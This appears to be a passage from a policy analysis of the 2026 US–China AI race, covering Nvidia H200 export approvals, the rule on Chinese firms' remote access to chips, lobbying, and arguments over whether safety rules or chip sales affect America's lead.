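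Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing's requirement that Chinese companies get permission to import the chips.

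Beijing approved the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia's licensed sales to China of Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company's forecast included no more of these sales.

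Both sides of the dispute over selling chips to China used the race to support their case. Anthropic and many of Biden's officials believed that the first country to reach AGI could gain lasting dominance, so they wanted to keep chips away from China. David Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan saw the race as a contest over whose technology the world would use. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said America would win when "the world runs on the American technology stack". On that view, a Chinese company that builds on Nvidia's chips is a customer America has kept. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to America.

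Officials who believed in a race could therefore support or oppose selling the chips, depending on what they thought the race was for. Other motives could also influence the decision. Nvidia wanted the revenue. Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney suggested that Trump may also have seen the chips as leverage in negotiations, because China controls much of the world's processing of rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

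The 25% tariff fits neither version of the race. If the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, taxing them doesn't make them safer. The tax also makes American technology less attractive, which works against any aim of making China depend on it. The tariff makes more sense as a way to raise money or defend an unpopular deal, so the race narrative probably didn't decide the matter.

### The measures of 2026

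After a year of accusations about distillation, the United States took measures against Chinese models, from the White House memo in April to the restriction on DeepSeek in federal procurement in October.

The narrative probably affected how officials responded. When one American company breaks another's terms of service, the other usually closes its accounts or sues. Because these companies were Chinese, the same kind of conduct became a matter for the National Security Agency and the FBI. Officials had another reason to step in, since an American court would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in Beijing. But that doesn't explain why they presented the companies' conduct as part of a national strategy.

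The most far-reaching measure of 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips. These companies could legally use American chips in foreign data centres, and the House had voted to stop them. On 16 November, without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department's export-control office filed a rule that does much of what the House voted for. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

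The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same speed. A Chinese company wanting to rent a cluster like that abroad would now need one with a licence.

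The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. It exempts companies based in the United States and systems that recommend products or videos. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year.

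The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the official reasons, warning that advanced models could help a hostile country develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. It covers companies based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so it doesn't treat Chinese people abroad as suspects. But it doesn't distinguish a supplier to the Chinese army from a company that makes chatbots, though officials will review each application separately.

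Fear of Chinese AI explains the rule's contents, but its timing may be due to a scandal. Huang had resigned the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company named in the Super Micro smuggling case. Morrison Foerster also notes that people expected Congress to question the administration closely about smuggled chips.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Kessler, who reportedly hurried the H200 approvals,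 runs the bureau, so the White House may have deliberately bypassed him.

### Evidence on lobbying and hearings

Transformer's investigation gives the fullest account of who promoted the race narrative. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models, told officials that the armed forces needed more AI to counter China. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million contract. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

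Some of the people who made these arguments now hold office, or have close ties to people who do. Michael Kratsios, who accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic, used to be a managing director at Scale. Jacob Helberg, who called it a heist, advises Palantir's chief executive. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain "global AI superiority".

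The other side of the chip dispute also has financial backers. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two research organisations that shaped Biden's thinking on China, and paid for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It has close links to Anthropic and is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses the funding.

The investigation shows that companies had motives and access and often got what they asked for, but it can't show that officials would have decided differently without them. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones, so the lobbying can't have been a single industry campaign, though it may have influenced which side won under each president.

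In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the national interest. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

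Leach quotes the head of a company that detects fake videos, who cautioned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Nvidia's chief scientist told them to be careful to preserve the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted American AI to strengthen democracy.

Leach did not count how often each belief came up, and few of her quotations mention China. She quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, dismissing a pause in AI development and comparing the industry to a gold rush, but the quoted passage doesn't mention foreign rivals. She writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but she classes only eight of the 21 as purely industry and another three as partly so. She shows that senators and companies used similar language, but she does not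 trace any vote or bill to it.

### "Mutually assured deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, made the main criticism of the policies that followed from the narrative. He does not ask whether there is a race. He asks whether a country that wanted to win one should abandon safety rules, an idea he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three premises are all true:

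1. A country that moves faster now gains a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow AI companies down a great deal.
3. Moving faster without those rules makes the country safer overall.

Abiri disputes the first premise by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites research in which environmental rules had little effect on competitiveness and encouraged cleaner technology. On the third, he lists dangers that deregulation would make worse: hacking and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. If both countries drop their safeguards to keep up with each other, both end up less secure.

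The first premise is the weakest for today's models. Abiri's percentages are differences in test scores, but the gap is also short in time. Believers in the strong race narrative would reply that even a short lead could become permanent once AI does most AI research. Abiri's answer would have to come from the third premise, since being first to build an AGI nobody can control is not a victory. The disagreement then depends on how likely that loss of control is, which the history of environmental rules can't settle.

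The rapid spread of AI is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If Chinese labs match American models within months and release the weights, American rules can't keep dangerous abilities from criminals for long. The tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 showed how quickly this can happen with hacking abilities. Rules for American developers would still give people some time to repair their software. Other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work no matter who made the model.

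### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted the premise of a race for the sake of argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated how much safety rules would reduce the American lead, considering laws like SB 53, which require the largest AI companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause a catastrophe.

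He started with two non-profits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, and estimated their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million for the same work. If training GPT-6 costs at least $25 billion, the tests add no more than 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He added 1% for the rules that campaigners are likely to ask for next. If America can train a model ten times as large as China's, a 2% increase in costs reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times.

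Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If every equal multiple of computing power adds the same amount of time, then losing a factor *f* shortens the lead by log₁₀(*f*) times one to two years. For a 2% increase in costs, log₁₀(1.02) is 0.0086, so the lead shrinks by three to six days.

He compares this with chip exports. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, about ten times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Nvidia could sell China its better chips. By the same formula, going from ten times to two would lose the United States between 8 and 17 months. Actual sales in 2026 were much smaller than in that projection, partly because Beijing turned away most of the chips.

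The measured lead of three or four months is much shorter than Alexander's estimate of one to two years. If ten times the computing power gives a lead of only three or four months, safety rules would shorten it by about a day and chip sales by two or three months. Both effects are smaller than under Alexander's estimate, but chip sales still matter far more than safety rules.

His estimate is less convincing about delay, because he treats it as a financial cost. If a law made a company wait a month for permission to release a model, the company could lose a quarter or more of a three- or four-month lead, even if the tests cost little. His conclusion holds for the laws he discusses, because they require disclosure and testing rather than permission, but it would not hold for a slow licensing system.

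Alexander also points out that safety rules might help America compete. SB 53 requires large companies to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and tracking devices on chips would make smuggling harder. He finds it suspicious that people who call safety rules a gift to China often support selling China chips. This criticism is fair to anyone who fears that China will reach AGI first. It is less fair to David Sacks, who saw the race as a contest to get the world to use American technology, though a cost of 1 or 2% would hardly decide that race either.

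### Whether denying chips speeds up Chinese ones

The Asia Society essay on the race is by Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He argues that refusing to sell China chips only makes it develop its own sooner. DeepSeek and Zhipu have adapted some of their models to Chinese chips, and he expects China eventually to sell models and chips together to other countries. Washington would then have less influence over China than it had when Chinese labs depended on Nvidia. He would limit export controls to clear military uses and the most dangerous weapons.

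Defenders of the controls reply that competition with China is real and that the controls have worked. Graylin grants that the restrictions on Chinese chipmakers had a near-term effect, that their products remain one or two generations behind, and that officials may know things the public doesn't. Marina Zhang thinks that the controls raised Chinese companies' costs and limited their access to the best hardware, but that they also pushed Beijing to develop alternatives. Graylin notes that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were getting stricter. That doesn't prove the controls failed, because the gap might have closed completely without them.

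Alexander doubts that selling chips would slow China's own industry. He argues that China has long wanted industrial independence and would take American chips while continuing to develop its own. Events in 2026 support his claim that China wants independence. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing turned most of the chips away, and Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said it preferred to create demand for Chinese ones. If China's programme had been driven only by American restrictions, the offer should have weakened it.

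Graylin could answer that the offer came too late. After three years of restrictions, Chinese officials had good reason to expect US policy to change again, and in November 2026 Nvidia did stop selling the chips. How much the controls accelerated Chinese chipmaking remains a guess, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Chinese factories' output is easier to judge. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia by the estimate Anthropic cites, so four years of controls have not yet led to a full substitute.

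Graylin argues for cooperation using the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which America is pursuing alone, while China collects hares by using ordinary AI in factories and hospitals. The comparison is flawed because it doesn't explain why one country couldn't build superintelligence by itself. It works better for safety, since neither country can be protected from a dangerous AI if the other builds it.

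### The Beijing summit and what followed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The day before the meeting began, Marina Zhang expected the most important bargaining to be over chips, AI models and supply chains, even if Taiwan and tariffs got more attention. China had just blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, and American regulators had tightened restrictions on Chinese laboratories that test electronics. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

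Both governments continued to restrict each other's access to their technology after the summit. The accusations against Moonshot, the advisory against six Chinese companies, the rule on rented chips and China's new border rules all came within the next six months.

The talks made slower progress. ChinaTechNews reports that on 26 September the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and scheduled the next session for November. That month Trump announced the "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen. The two governments now have a regular channel on AI, which they lacked before the summit, but have published no limits on what either may build. Bessent, whom the Journal had identified as the talks' leader, had since threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies, and his department had helped to write the rule on rented chips.
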